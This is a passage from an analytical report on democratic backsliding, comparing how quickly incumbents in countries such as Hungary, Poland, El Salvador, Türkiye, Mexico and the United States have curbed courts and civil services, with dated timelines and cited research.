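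Grillo and Prato give the example of Matteo Salvini, who clashed with Italy's president in 2018 over the choice of finance minister. A less controversial candidate got the post, but Salvini's approval rating rose by nine points during the dispute. A series of such episodes could look like a patient attempt at capture even if the incumbent never meant to go further.

### Which checks fall first

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, looked for a common order in which institutions eroded across 69 completed declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. Democracy broke down in 62 and survived in seven. The paper uses 31 V-Dem indicators on a scale from 0 to 4: seven for horizontal accountability (courts, legislatures and other state bodies), 13 for diagonal accountability (media and civil society) and 11 for vertical accountability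 (elections and parties).

Their method, which comes from evolutionary biology, compares the indicators in pairs. If voting rights score higher than court independence more than half the time, the method treats voting rights as falling later. Each indicator's final score is the number of indicators that usually score above it minus the number that usually score below it, so a high score means an early fall. Years in which nothing changes count only once, so a two-year decline and a ten-year decline with the same sequence look identical, and the results don't measure speed.

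Horizontal accountability (such as parliamentary inquiries) usually fell first, then diagonal (the media and civil society), then vertical (such as the right to vote). Sato and colleagues had expected diagonal accountability to fall first, based on Juan Linz's 1978 study of democratic breakdowns. The order fits the idea that incumbents avoid alarming people, since blocking a parliamentary inquiry attracts less attention than taking away the right to vote, which was among the last to be lost.

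The order varied somewhat. In countries with more democratic experience, censorship and repression of civil society came earlier, perhaps because established courts and election bodies were harder to attack. In declines since 1994, the courts and the conduct of elections deteriorated earlier than in previous declines.

The sequence was similar whether or not democracy survived, but legislative oversight, parliamentary investigations and the independence of the election commission declined earlier in the countries where it broke down. Sato and colleagues suggest treating these early declines as warning signs, though seven cases where democracy survived are too few to establish how reliable they are.

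A more basic problem is that the method compares levels, not changes. Suppose press freedom scores 2 throughout a decline while court independence drops from 4 to 3. The method would count press freedom as falling first because its score is always lower, even though it never fell. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume a given score means the same on every indicator. They also cite a comparison of the eight largest declines between 2010 and 2020, in which governments typically repressed the media, universities and civil society before they changed formal institutions such as elections. Elections decline late in both studies, but it is less clear that courts and legislatures generally fall before the press.

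### Four routes to control

How fast an incumbent can move also depends on the means available. In *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, Riedl, McCoy and colleagues compare 15 countries and distinguish four routes to backsliding.

| Route | Incumbent's position | Usual method | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative capture | Leads a disciplined majority | Laws, constitutional amendments, appointments | Hungary, India, Moldova, Poland, Serbia, Türkiye |
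| Plebiscitary override | Popular but lacks a legislative majority | Referendums, often to replace the constitution | Ecuador, Venezuela |
| Executive power grab | Lacks both a legislative majority and enough support to win a constitutional referendum | Decrees, loyalist appointments, emergency powers, sometimes closing parliament | Brazil, Malawi, Tunisia |
| Elite collusion | Shares power with other elites | Deals that keep power rotating among them | Benin, Guatemala, Indonesia, Nicaragua |

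Legislative capture is the most common route in this group. Riedl and colleagues picked countries to illustrate the different routes and outcomes, so the numbers don't show how common each route is worldwide.

Legislative capture suits a patient incumbent because little appears to change. Parliament still meets, with opposition members in it. The government can put a harmful clause in a long bill full of popular measures, or change procedural rules that few people pay attention to. With a large enough majority it can also choose the judges, which is why control of the courts often comes next. But the incumbent claims legitimacy from winning elections, so the opposition can still compete, though on increasingly unfair terms.

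The other two routes to a dominant executive are more visible. President Saïed openly closed Tunisia's parliament, and later sought approval for a new constitution in a referendum. Incumbents also switch routes as their position improves. When Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998, his party and its allies had about a third of the seats in the legislature. He used a referendum to start replacing the constitution, won a majority under the new rules and then worked through the legislature.

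### Haste in Ecuador, patience in Türkiye

Rafael Correa became president of Ecuador in 2007, when his party held no seats in Congress. Congress had removed three presidents in the previous decade, as Arceneaux notes. Correa called for a constitutional assembly from his first day in office, according to I-CONnect's *Why Does Ecuador Keep Writing New Constitutions?*, and voters approved it in April, when his support was above 70%.

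The existing constitution did not provide for a constituent assembly, so the courts could have stopped Correa, but they gave way. Riedl and colleagues also fault the opposition parties, which did not fight the referendum and then failed to coordinate in the assembly election. Correa's side won a supermajority, and within about two years he had a new constitution and a legislative majority.

Correa was weak in Congress, and his popularity with the public might not have lasted. Delay would also have given Congress time to move against him. The same strategy fails without public support. In November 2025, Ecuadorian voters overwhelmingly rejected President Daniel Noboa's referendum and stopped his attempt to replace the constitution that Correa's assembly had written (Martinez-Moscoso, *The People's Verdict*).

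Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, the AKP, had the parliamentary majority that Correa lacked. It had campaigned on the rule of law and civil freedoms, and its early pro-European reforms won praise abroad. But the AKP had Islamist roots, and earlier Turkish governments had repeatedly turned laws meant to protect democracy against Islamists, Kurds and the radical left. An open attack on the courts would have invited the use of those laws against the AKP. According to Carrier and Carothers, Erdoğan instead clashed with judges over issues where much of the public agreed with him, then used the resulting discontent to justify constitutional changes in 2010. His government later used the old laws against its own critics.

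Correa moved fast because he had no foothold in Congress and might have lost his chance by waiting. Erdoğan could wait because he could keep winning elections while his party gained control of the state. Weakness alone does not explain the difference, since both leaders faced institutions that could have removed them.

This explanation assumes that Erdoğan intended to dismantle checks from the beginning, but he may have started as a sincere reformer and changed course later. It is hard to say when his rule became autocratic. An essay from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, suggests the end of his second term in 2011 or his move to the presidency in 2014 as possible dates. In the model above, a sincere reformer and a patient autocrat would have made the same choices in 2005.

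### Leaders who attacked many checks at once

Incumbents with secure majorities sometimes hurry, as weak ones do. Examples include the Orbán government in Hungary and the PiS government in Poland. In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele's party won a supermajority in 2021, then replaced every judge on the constitutional court. All three governments could act through legislation, and none could be sure of keeping the same majority after the next election. In the model, capture can also be fast under a popular leader. When voters want major change and are only mildly suspicious, they accept the largest possible reform at once.

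In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) argue that very popular incumbents attack checks on their power because voters tolerate it, while very unpopular ones do so because they have no other way to stay in office. Democracy is safest when the incumbent's popularity is in between. This helps explain which incumbents will attack checks, but not how quickly. In the model, the incumbent decides whether to take each step, but chance determines how much security in office the step brings, so the model cannot explain why one incumbent chooses a larger step than another.

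Donald Trump's second term is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that incumbents move fast because they are weak. Carrier and Carothers point out that he returned to office with his party in control of both houses of Congress, a friendly Supreme Court and a loyal base. Yet within months his administration had acted against internal watchdogs, judges, state governments, the media, law firms and universities. Some law firms made deals with the administration within weeks of its first orders against their competitors. In India, similar pressure on critics built over years.

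Trump's fast start is easy to explain after the fact, but a slow start would have been just as easy to explain by his control of Congress. His position may have been weaker than it looked, since Republican majorities were slim, midterm elections were less than two years away, and the Constitution bars a third term. Moving slowly would also have done little to hide his intentions after he tried to overturn the 2020 election.

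The means available to him are a better explanation. He used executive orders, dismissals and funding threats instead of legislation. These can take effect within days, while restructuring a court system requires new laws.

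## How quickly have courts been captured?

Governments with enough votes have moved against a constitutional court within days or weeks. Governments have taken anywhere from one day to several years to gain a loyal majority on that court, and usually longer to capture the lower courts. Much of the difference between countries comes from how long the government had to wait for the votes, a vacancy or a crisis.

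*Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) judges a court's independence by whether it can constrain politicians when it matters most without suffering retaliation. A court can pass this test even if politicians can override its rulings. Canada's parliament can override its Supreme Court, for example, but most observers still consider the court independent. The clearest warning sign is a change that weakens a court soon after it has ruled against the government.

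### What each method requires

| Method | What the incumbent needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the court | A simple majority if ordinary law sets the number of judges; otherwise a constitutional amendment | Hungary, about a year after the government took office |
| Lowering the retirement age | A simple majority, unless the constitution fixes the age | Hungary, in force after 19 months |
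| Removing judges | Often a supermajority; sometimes emergency powers or force | El Salvador, on the new legislature's first day |
| Controlling appointments | Enough votes to change the selection rules, then vacancies | Hungary, new rules in under two months but a majority of new judges only after about three years |
| Narrowing the court's powers | A simple majority for procedure; often a supermajority for jurisdiction | Poland, new voting rules after five weeks |
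| Ignoring rulings | Only defiance | Poland, within four months |

According to Kosař and Šipulová's *Comparative Court-Packing* (2022), enlarging a court is the most common way to change its majority, perhaps because no sitting judge loses a job. Enlargement can still take years if legislators resist. In Arizona, according to Versteeg, a bill to expand the supreme court from five judges to seven failed in 2011 and 2015 before passing in 2016. *Packing State Supreme Courts*, which covers every change in the size of a US state supreme court since 1789, finds that expansion has been more likely in states with little political competition.

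Removing judges is faster but harder to present as routine. After Peruvian President Alberto Fujimori's self-coup in 1992, his government suspended the constitution and dismissed high court justices along with more than 134 other judges and prosecutors, according to DPLF's *Mass Removal of Justice Operators*. Lowering the retirement age also removes judges, but it looks neutral because it applies to every judge.

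An incumbent who relies on ordinary vacancies may have to wait much longer. Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan would have let him appoint six extra justices to the US Supreme Court at once. The plan failed, but deaths and retirements let him appoint seven of the nine justices by the end of 1941.

Constitutional reforms of the courts can speed up justices' departures. *The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America* (Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán, 2026) covers almost 4,000 high court justices between 1900 and 2021. In a year without such a reform, a justice had about a 15% chance of leaving. The chance rose to 28% in a year with a reform that weakened the court, and to 43% if the reform weakened it in three ways at once. On a nine-member court, those figures imply about 1.4, 2.5 and 3.9 departures, so even the harshest reforms would not usually open up a majority in one year. Even reforms meant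 to strengthen courts raised the chance, to 21%. A government can use such a reform to choose the judges while promising them more power. These averages cover military regimes as well as democracies, and they leave out changes made by ordinary law.

A government can defy a court without any preparation, though it can lose legitimacy by doing so. Courts have little protection against defiance. As Versteeg points out, judges can declare an attack on their court unlawful, but the ruling works only if the politicians behind the attack obey it.

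### Five countries, dated

The table lists separate times for the first decisive act, control of the top court, and the main move against lower courts, all measured from the event in the second column.

| Country | Starting point | First decisive act | New majority or leadership at the top court | Main move against lower courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | 1 May 2021: new legislature with a two-thirds majority for the president | Same day | Same day | 31 August 2021 (122 days) |
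| Hungary | 29 May 2010: government takes office with a two-thirds majority | July 2010 (under 2 months) | 2013 (about 3 years) | January 2012 (19 months) |
| Poland | 16 November 2015: government takes office with a simple majority | 25 November 2015 (9 days) | 21 December 2016 (401 days) | December 2017 (25 months) |
| Türkiye | November 2002: government takes office | 12 September 2010 (almost 8 years) | Gradual, until about 2016 | 16 July 2016 (over 13 years) |
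| Mexico | 1 September 2024: new Congress meets | 15 September 2024 (14 days) | 1 September 2025 (365 days) | Elections in 2025 and 2027 |

**El Salvador.** Nayib Bukele had been president for 700 days when his party's new supermajority took its seats. That evening the legislature dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and swore in replacements. The constitution allows two-thirds of the legislature to remove judges, but only for causes set out in law. The judges ruled their own dismissal unconstitutional but were removed anyway. Four months later, legislators passed a law retiring judges who were over 60 or had served for 30 years, roughly a third of the judiciary. Three days after that, the new chamber ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, despite a constitutional ban.

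In Hungary, Viktor Orbán had a two-thirds majority from the start, but he left the sitting constitutional judges in place. His party first changed how parliament nominated judges. In November 2010, after the court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took away most of the court's power to review budget and tax laws. In 2011, it expanded the court from 11 judges to 15. Kosař and Šipulová note that full control still took several years, because the earlier judges kept their seats until their terms ended.

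Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. The country's Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice both ruled against the measure in 2012. By then the government had filled many of the senior posts, so the rulings came too late to undo much of the change.

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) could not amend the constitution, so it exploited a dispute over vacancies on the Constitutional Tribunal. The outgoing parliament had elected five judges, two of them to seats that were not yet vacant. The new parliament annulled all five elections and chose its own candidates on 2 December 2015, 16 days after the government took office. President Andrzej Duda swore in four of them within hours, before the Tribunal ruled the next day that three of the original elections were valid.

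The Tribunal went on resisting for another year. PiS required it to hear most cases with at least 13 judges, decide them by a two-thirds majority and take them in order of arrival. When the Tribunal struck down these rules in March 2016, the government refused to publish the judgment. Although PiS had attacked the Tribunal within days of taking office, it gained control only when the Tribunal president's term expired in December 2016 and Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska, who then put the hostile vice-president on enforced leave.

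The other courts took even longer. Laws passed in December 2017 let parliament choose the judges on the council that nominates new judges, and lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age. PiS also expanded that court from 81 judges to 120. Many ordinary judges continued to rule against the government until PiS lost power in 2023. Even so, Versteeg concludes that the government largely succeeded in eroding judicial independence.

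**Türkiye.** In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party had enough seats to send constitutional amendments to a referendum, but not enough to pass them alone. Voters approved amendments that expanded the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 17 and enlarged the council that appoints and disciplines judges. (Kosař and Šipulová list this expansion and Hungary's under 2012, but both were earlier.) The enlarged court did not immediately side with the government. In April 2014, for example, it ordered the government to lift a ban on Twitter.

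The decisive move against the lower courts came almost 14 years into Erdoğan's rule, after the failed coup of 15 July 2016. The next day, the council suspended about 2,700 judges and prosecutors, close to a fifth of the total. That speed suggests that officials had compiled much of the list beforehand.

**Mexico.** President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had been in office for nearly six years when the new Congress met. His coalition was one vote short of two-thirds in the Senate until an opposition senator changed sides. *The Global Assault on the Judiciary* (Haggard and Tiede, 2024) describes the resulting reform, which López Obrador signed on 15 September 2024. Its main change was to replace appointed judges with elected ones. It also reduced the size of the Supreme Court, raised the number of votes needed to declare a law unconstitutional and created a new disciplinary tribunal. In November,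 seven of the Supreme Court's 11 judges were ready to strike down part of the reform, but they needed eight votes.

According to Judicature's *Mexico's Judicial Elections* (2026), Mexico's judicial reform replaced nearly all federal and state judges. Supporters argued that elections would make a corrupt and remote judiciary answer to the public. Elected judges can be independent, so the switch to elections does not prove capture. The greater concern is who picks the candidates. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Judicial Elections Will Worsen, Not Alleviate, Mexico's Judicial Corruption Problem* (2025) explains that evaluation committees draw up the lists and that the executive, legislature and judiciary can veto names. The governing party controlled two of those three branches. The judges were replaced quickly, but assessing the new court's independence will require a record of its rulings in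 cases where the government has a lot to lose.

In El Salvador, Poland and Mexico, the government took its first decisive step toward capturing the courts within two weeks of having the votes. The time needed to write laws did not hold these leaders back. An incumbent who has a supermajority at the start of a three-year period could therefore take over the top court early in that period, while one without a supermajority might have to wait for an election.

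### How common are attacks on courts?

*Judicial Backsliding … and resurgence* (Tiede, 2024) provides a base rate that is not limited to well-known cases. It examines 98 electoral democracies between 1990 and 2021 for statistically significant worsening in three measures.

| Type of decline | Countries with at least one | Share of the 98 | Minimum yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purges of judges | 49 | 50% | 1.9% |
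| Lower independence of the high court | 36 | 37% | 1.4% |
| Court packing | 27 | 28% | 1.1% |

Each yearly rate is the number of countries with an episode divided by the 2,513 country-years in Tiede's statistical models. These rates are minimums because some countries had more than one episode. For an average electoral democracy, they imply at least a 4% chance that court packing will begin during a four-year term and at least an 8% chance of a purge.

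Those chances are for the start of a decline, which is much more common than capture. Tiede's lists include Germany in 2021 and Uruguay in 2013, although the government had not taken over the courts in either country. Like V-Dem's autocratization episodes, the figures also leave out attempts that failed early.

Tiede's dates also give a rough idea of how long an attack on a court takes to have an effect. In the 13 countries with a year listed for all three types of decline, the median gap between the first purge or packing and the first drop in high court independence is three years. Both happened in the same year in El Salvador, while the gap was one year in Hungary, two in Poland and six in Türkiye. In Brazil and Ecuador, independence fell first. Some of the longest gaps, such as Moldova's 15 years, span different governments and probably do not reflect a single plan.

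Attacks on courts were more likely under populist leaders and where other checks, such as legislative oversight, had already weakened. Party control of the legislature made no significant difference to when attacks began. This seems to conflict with the five timelines, in which governments waited until they had the votes, but party control is a cruder measure than a supermajority and may affect whether an attack succeeds more than whether a leader attempts one.

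A country's history also affects how strong the taboo is against replacing a whole court. *Los legados de la inestabilidad judicial en América Latina* (Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola, 2017) counted the years between 1900 and 2010 in which most supreme court justices left office. There were 26 such years in El Salvador, 22 in Bolivia, three in Costa Rica and none in the United States. Some of these departures were terms expiring together, but the study also found that each purge made later ones more likely.

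### The United States: the same courts, less obedience

V-Dem's score for judicial constraints on the US executive fell from 0.90 in 2024 to 0.84 in 2025, although Donald Trump's administration has not changed how long federal judges serve or enlarged the Supreme Court, whose size has been the same since 1869. Nord and colleagues call this the lowest level since 1900. Three of the five indicators behind the score declined substantially: compliance with the Supreme Court, compliance with other courts, and the Supreme Court's independence. The score for legislative constraints fell much more, from 0.86 to 0.61.

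The best available count of alleged disobedience covers the administration's first six months. By July 2025, plaintiffs or judges had accused it of flouting court orders in about a third of the more than 160 lawsuits with a substantive ruling, according to figures that Carrier and Carothers quote. The disputed orders included one to release frozen federal grants, one to stop deporting a group of Venezuelans and one to keep paying for lawyers for children who had crossed the border alone. Officials denied that some orders were valid, read others narrowly or were slow to comply. These accusations are not findings of contempt, but accusations in more than 50 cases are hard to explain as a few misunderstandings.

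The administration has also pressured individual judges. Trump called for judges to be impeached, and the Justice Department filed a misconduct complaint against James Boasberg, the judge in the Venezuelan case. Another federal judge later dismissed the complaint. Anonymous threats against judges who had ruled against the administration reached record levels. Some judges received pizzas they had not ordered, sent in the name of a colleague's murdered son.

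The administration has had many successes at the Supreme Court. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) lists orders that, while lawsuits continued, let it cut research grants, deport people to countries other than their own and nearly close the Department of Education. In June 2025 the justices also ruled that lower courts generally could not block a policy nationwide.

But the court has also ruled against Trump on matters he cared about. In April 2025 it told the administration to facilitate the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom officials had wrongly deported to El Salvador. They brought him back eight weeks later to face criminal charges. In May the justices stopped the government from deporting Venezuelans under a 1798 wartime law without giving them a fair chance to object. In December the justices refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard around Chicago, and he announced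 the troops' withdrawal about a week later. The ruling against his tariffs followed in early 2026. Verfassungsblog's survey, from March 2026, came before the justices heard arguments on Trump's order to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States.

In these cases the administration delayed, complained or looked for another legal route, but it did not declare a Supreme Court judgment void, as the Polish government in effect did in 2016. The administration's resistance to lower courts has been more serious.

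The administration argues that the Constitution vests executive power in the president, and that unelected judges have been making policy decisions that belong to him. Vice President JD Vance has said that judges "aren't allowed to control the executive's legitimate power". The administration also says that it has obeyed the orders that bound it. In the Venezuelan case, it argued that the judge's spoken instruction to turn the planes around was not binding, and that the planes had already left US airspace when the written order appeared.

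The administration has won some of these arguments. The Supreme Court lifted the order in the Venezuelan case because the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong place, and its frequent intervention suggests that some district judges went too far. A count of disputes with judges therefore overstates how often the administration was wrong about the law. But these wins don't show that it complied with the orders, because a party must normally obey an order until a higher court suspends it. If the government can act first and win the appeal later, a court order may do little for the people it has already deported or stopped paying.

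The June 2025 ruling on nationwide orders can also slow the courts' response. Presidents of both parties had complained that a single district judge could halt a national policy. Now challengers who want broad protection often have to bring a class action on behalf of everyone affected or find a state willing to sue. Both can work, but they require extra steps, and the policy may take effect before those are complete.

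## How quickly have civil services been captured?

Officials who have to carry out an order can object before the government deports anyone or cancels a grant, whereas courts usually rule afterward. Governments have dismissed the most exposed of these officials in a day and stripped others of legal protection within weeks. Replacing them with people who are both loyal and competent has taken much longer.

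Civil servants check a leader mostly by doing their jobs. They apply the same rules to the leader's friends and opponents, keep records that auditors and journalists can use, and point out when an order is illegal. If the leader insists, they can delay, leak, refuse or resign.

In February 2025, the US Justice Department told prosecutors in New York to drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of their office, refused and resigned, and several colleagues followed. The department found another lawyer to sign the request to dismiss the case. The resignations made the dispute public but did not stop the dismissal. The judge dismissed the charges permanently, so the government could not pressure Adams by threatening to refile them.

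Officials can use the same powers to obstruct lawful policies they dislike, which is why reformers of every party complain about them.

The civil service constrains some leaders more than others. Carrier and Carothers found that Trump has put unusual effort into controlling the executive branch, partly because its internal rules limited what a president could do. Orbán in Hungary and PiS in Poland already directed their ministries through their parliamentary majorities.

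| Country | Starting point | Step | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 January 2025: Trump returns to office | Dismissal of 17 inspectors general | 4 days |
| Hungary | 29 May 2010: government takes office | Law allowing dismissal without reasons | Under 2 months |
| Poland | 16 November 2015: government takes office | Parliament votes to end competitions for senior posts | 44 days |
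| Türkiye | 15 July 2016: failed coup | Decree dismissing about 50,000 officials | 48 days |
| United States | 20 January 2025: Trump returns to office | About 8,000 policy posts lose protection | 499 days |

### Dismissing the watchdogs

Watchdogs are easy to remove because there are so few of them. On 24 January 2025, the inspectors general received a two-sentence email that dismissed them because of "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. The law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither.

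Eight of the inspectors general sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost undoubtedly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. The law would have protected them for only 30 days, since Trump could have given the required notice and then lawfully dismissed them again. He had already nominated successors at four of the eight agencies. In July 2026, 18 months after the email, the judge was still scheduling arguments over whether the government owed them any other remedy.

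In February 2025, Trump also dismissed the director of the Office of Government Ethics and Hampton Dellinger, head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. A trial judge reinstated Dellinger, but the removal took effect again on 5 March (Roll Call, *Appeals court allows Trump removal of Hampton Dellinger*, 2025). In August, Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak employment figures. Official statistics are also a check on a government, because voters use them to judge its performance.

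### Removing job protection

Most civil servants have legal protection against arbitrary dismissal, and a government usually has to change a law or regulation to remove it. A government with a parliamentary majority can do this in weeks.

In July 2010, Orbán's government in Hungary gained the power to dismiss government officials on two months' notice without giving a reason. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in February 2011 but left it in force until the end of May, so ministers could use it for nearly eleven months. A later law let managers dismiss officials in whom they had lost confidence. In July 2012, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had denied proper access to a court to a woman dismissed in 2010, because without stated reasons she had nothing to contest.

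In Poland, PiS amended the Civil Service Act at the end of December 2015, replacing open competitions for senior posts with direct appointment. The amendments also dropped a rule that the head of the civil service must not have belonged to a political party in the previous five years. About 1,600 senior officials would lose their jobs 30 days after the law took effect unless they received a new offer, so ministers could remove them without accusing them of wrongdoing or sending dismissal letters.

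The American change took far longer. In October 2020, Trump created Schedule F, a category of policy posts without normal job protection. President Joe Biden revoked it and issued regulations to make it harder to revive. Trump ordered its return on his first day back in office, but the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, first had to write new regulations. Its final rule took effect on 9 March 2026. On 3 June, Trump moved about 8,000 posts into the category, now called Schedule Policy/Career, and gave agencies seven days to notify the people in them. Biden's regulations didn't stop the change, but they and the rule-making process delayed it by more than a year.

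*Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that OPM had estimated that about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the workforce, could lose these protections. The first 8,000 workers to lose them are less than a fifth of that number, but they are influential. They include senior advisers and people who draft regulations or help decide who receives federal grants.

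Staff in these posts lose the right to appeal against dismissal. They also can't complain to the Office of Special Counsel about retaliation for whistleblowing, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* explains. Instead, each agency has to create its own process for those complaints. An official who reports wrongdoing by the agency's leaders may therefore depend on those leaders for protection.

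In June, an administration official told reporters that no further posts were in the pipeline. Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that by mid-August the State Department was looking for more to convert. A week later, Wagner (2026) reported in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* that agencies were advertising jobs as already in the category or planned for it. Opponents are challenging both the rule and the June order in court. One lawsuit dates from February 2025, but the courts largely put such cases on hold until OPM finished the rule. The plaintiffs in that lawsuit updated it on 24 June 2026 with Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026).

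### Screening applicants

A government can also change the civil service through hiring. In May 2025, OPM introduced an essay question asking applicants for non-political jobs how they would help advance Trump's executive orders and policy priorities. More than 70,000 job postings have included it, according to AFSCME (2026), a public employees' union that is suing over it. In September 2026, after the question had been in use for more than 15 months, a federal court in Boston blocked the requirement while the case continues, finding that the unions were likely to show it violated free speech.

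Unless officials kept records of how they used the answers, it will be hard to tell whether the question changed who got hired. It may also have discouraged people from applying.

Governments can also create more political posts. Trump established a new category of political appointee, Schedule G, by executive order. Newhouse (2026), in *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification*, reports that the administration has begun using Schedule G but has not yet written it into regulations.

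### Mass departures

Türkiye's government carried out by far the largest purge in the table. It blamed the coup attempt of July 2016, in which about 250 people died, on followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who had spent decades building a network inside the state. Under a state of emergency, the cabinet issued decrees that dismissed everyone on an attached list, without individual hearings. One decree on 1 September dismissed about 50,000 people, and the total reached about 125,000 within two years.

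The threat was real, but the lists included many people who were not plausibly involved in the coup, such as academics who had signed a petition against military operations in Kurdish areas. In early 2017 the government created a commission to review the dismissals. Over the next six years, the commission worked through about 127,000 applications and reinstated roughly one applicant in seven.

In the United States, more than 300,000 people, around one in eight federal employees, left the government in 2025. Most resigned, retired or accepted an offer of paid leave followed by departure. Some would have left anyway, so the total overstates the effect of Trump's policies. The White House says the federal workforce is now the smallest since 1966.

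The Turkish government chose whom to remove, while most of the Americans who left chose to go. An incumbent has less control over who leaves voluntarily, but voluntary departures can still weaken an agency's ability to check the incumbent's power. People who object to the new leadership or can easily find work elsewhere are the most likely to accept a buyout, so an agency can lose many of its most independent staff without dismissing any of them.

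### Should an elected president control the executive branch?

Trump's lawyers defend many of these steps with the unitary executive theory, under which the US Constitution gives the president control over the entire executive branch, including inspectors general and the leaders of agencies that Congress made independent. The democratic argument for the theory is that voters elect the president but not the people who write regulations, so if the president cannot remove those people, voters cannot hold anyone responsible for what they do.

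The administration also argues that civil servants have become too difficult to dismiss. The White House's June 2026 order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, cites figures showing that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter think they could remove a seriously poor performer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that career staff in Trump's first term refused to help draft rules they disagreed with. It also cites a poll in which a plurality of senior federal employees in Washington said they would ignore a lawful order from Trump if they considered it bad policy.

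An answer about a hypothetical order is weak evidence of what officials actually do. Still, an official who behaved that way would be blocking a policy people had voted for. Other democracies also let governments replace some of their closest officials. Germany's federal ministers, for example, can have the top officials in their ministries retired at any time.

Critics reply that the president's duty is to carry out the laws Congress passes, and that Congress deliberately put some decisions beyond the president's personal control. They also fear a return to patronage, in which leaders give government jobs to their supporters. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, says the new category involves no loyalty tests and is meant for removing people who won't carry out lawful orders. But an official who refuses an unlawful order is now as easy to dismiss as someone who refuses a lawful one. Because the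 official can't appeal, the agency that gave the order decides whether the refusal was justified.

The Supreme Court has accepted much of the administration's theory as it applies to the heads of independent agencies. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, although the law allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Lower courts ruled for her, relying on the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*, but the Supreme Court kept her out of office while it considered the case. On 29 June 2026 it overruled the precedent by six votes to three.

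The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning of the majority and the dissent. The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. It reasoned that an agency uses that power when it issues binding rules, sues on behalf of the government or decides cases against private parties, so the president must be able to remove its leaders. The dissenting justices answered that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress has created independent agencies since 1887. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the majority had given the president "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

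On the same day, the court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its distinct history. Members of dozens of other commissions probably now serve only as long as the president wants them. Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of them to agree, before a commission can act. It could also take back the powers it gave these commissions, but Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto such a law.

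The ruling did not decide what happens to ordinary civil servants. The leading case on them concerns Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, two immigration judges who, despite their title, were Justice Department employees. The department dismissed them in February 2025 without giving a reason. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled that the attorney general's constitutional power to remove them overrode their legal protection. The board classed them as inferior officers, officials who exercise some executive authority under a superior's supervision.

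*Brief of Professor Nicholas R. Bednar and Professor Amy J. Wildermuth* (2026) argues that the board's test would leave no inferior officer with job protection and would affect thousands of employees. If the test stands, an administration could dismiss many of them without first moving their posts into Schedule Policy/Career.

In June 2026 a federal appeals court agreed to hear the case with all its judges. It is due to hear arguments by late December (Ricketts, 2026, *Quick Take*). Ricketts warns that a case less favourable to civil servants may reach the Supreme Court first. In early December another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge's separate challenge to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). So nearly two years after the first dismissals, federal employees still do not know how much protection they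 have.

### The shortage of loyal and competent staff

An incumbent can silence a watchdog by leaving the post empty. Using an agency against opponents requires people who can run tax audits, draft regulations that survive in court or manage a large budget, and who are willing to do so for an improper purpose.

Suppose one applicant in five could do a senior job well and one in ten would put the leader's wishes above the law. If the two traits are unrelated, one in 50 has both. Filling 8,000 posts would then require 400,000 applicants, but only 40,000 would be needed if the leader cared only about competence. If skilled people are less willing to break the law, perhaps because they have professional reputations to protect, the leader would need even more applicants.

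Competent subordinates can also be dangerous to a leader. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin model a ruler choosing a close adviser. A more capable adviser is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler would succeed, and so when betrayal is worthwhile. Weak rulers therefore prefer mediocre advisers. The model is about dictators, but an elected leader who plans to break the law has a similar reason to avoid advisers with good judgment and other career options.

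Research on patronage suggests that public programmes perform measurably worse when governments choose managers for loyalty. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, compared US federal programmes using performance grades from the George W. Bush administration. Programmes run by political appointees got lower grades than those run by career managers. The appointees had more formal education and more varied careers, but neither was related to performance. Career managers had more experience in the agency and more time in the job, and both were related to better performance. A government can hire managers quickly, but they will still need years to gain that experience.

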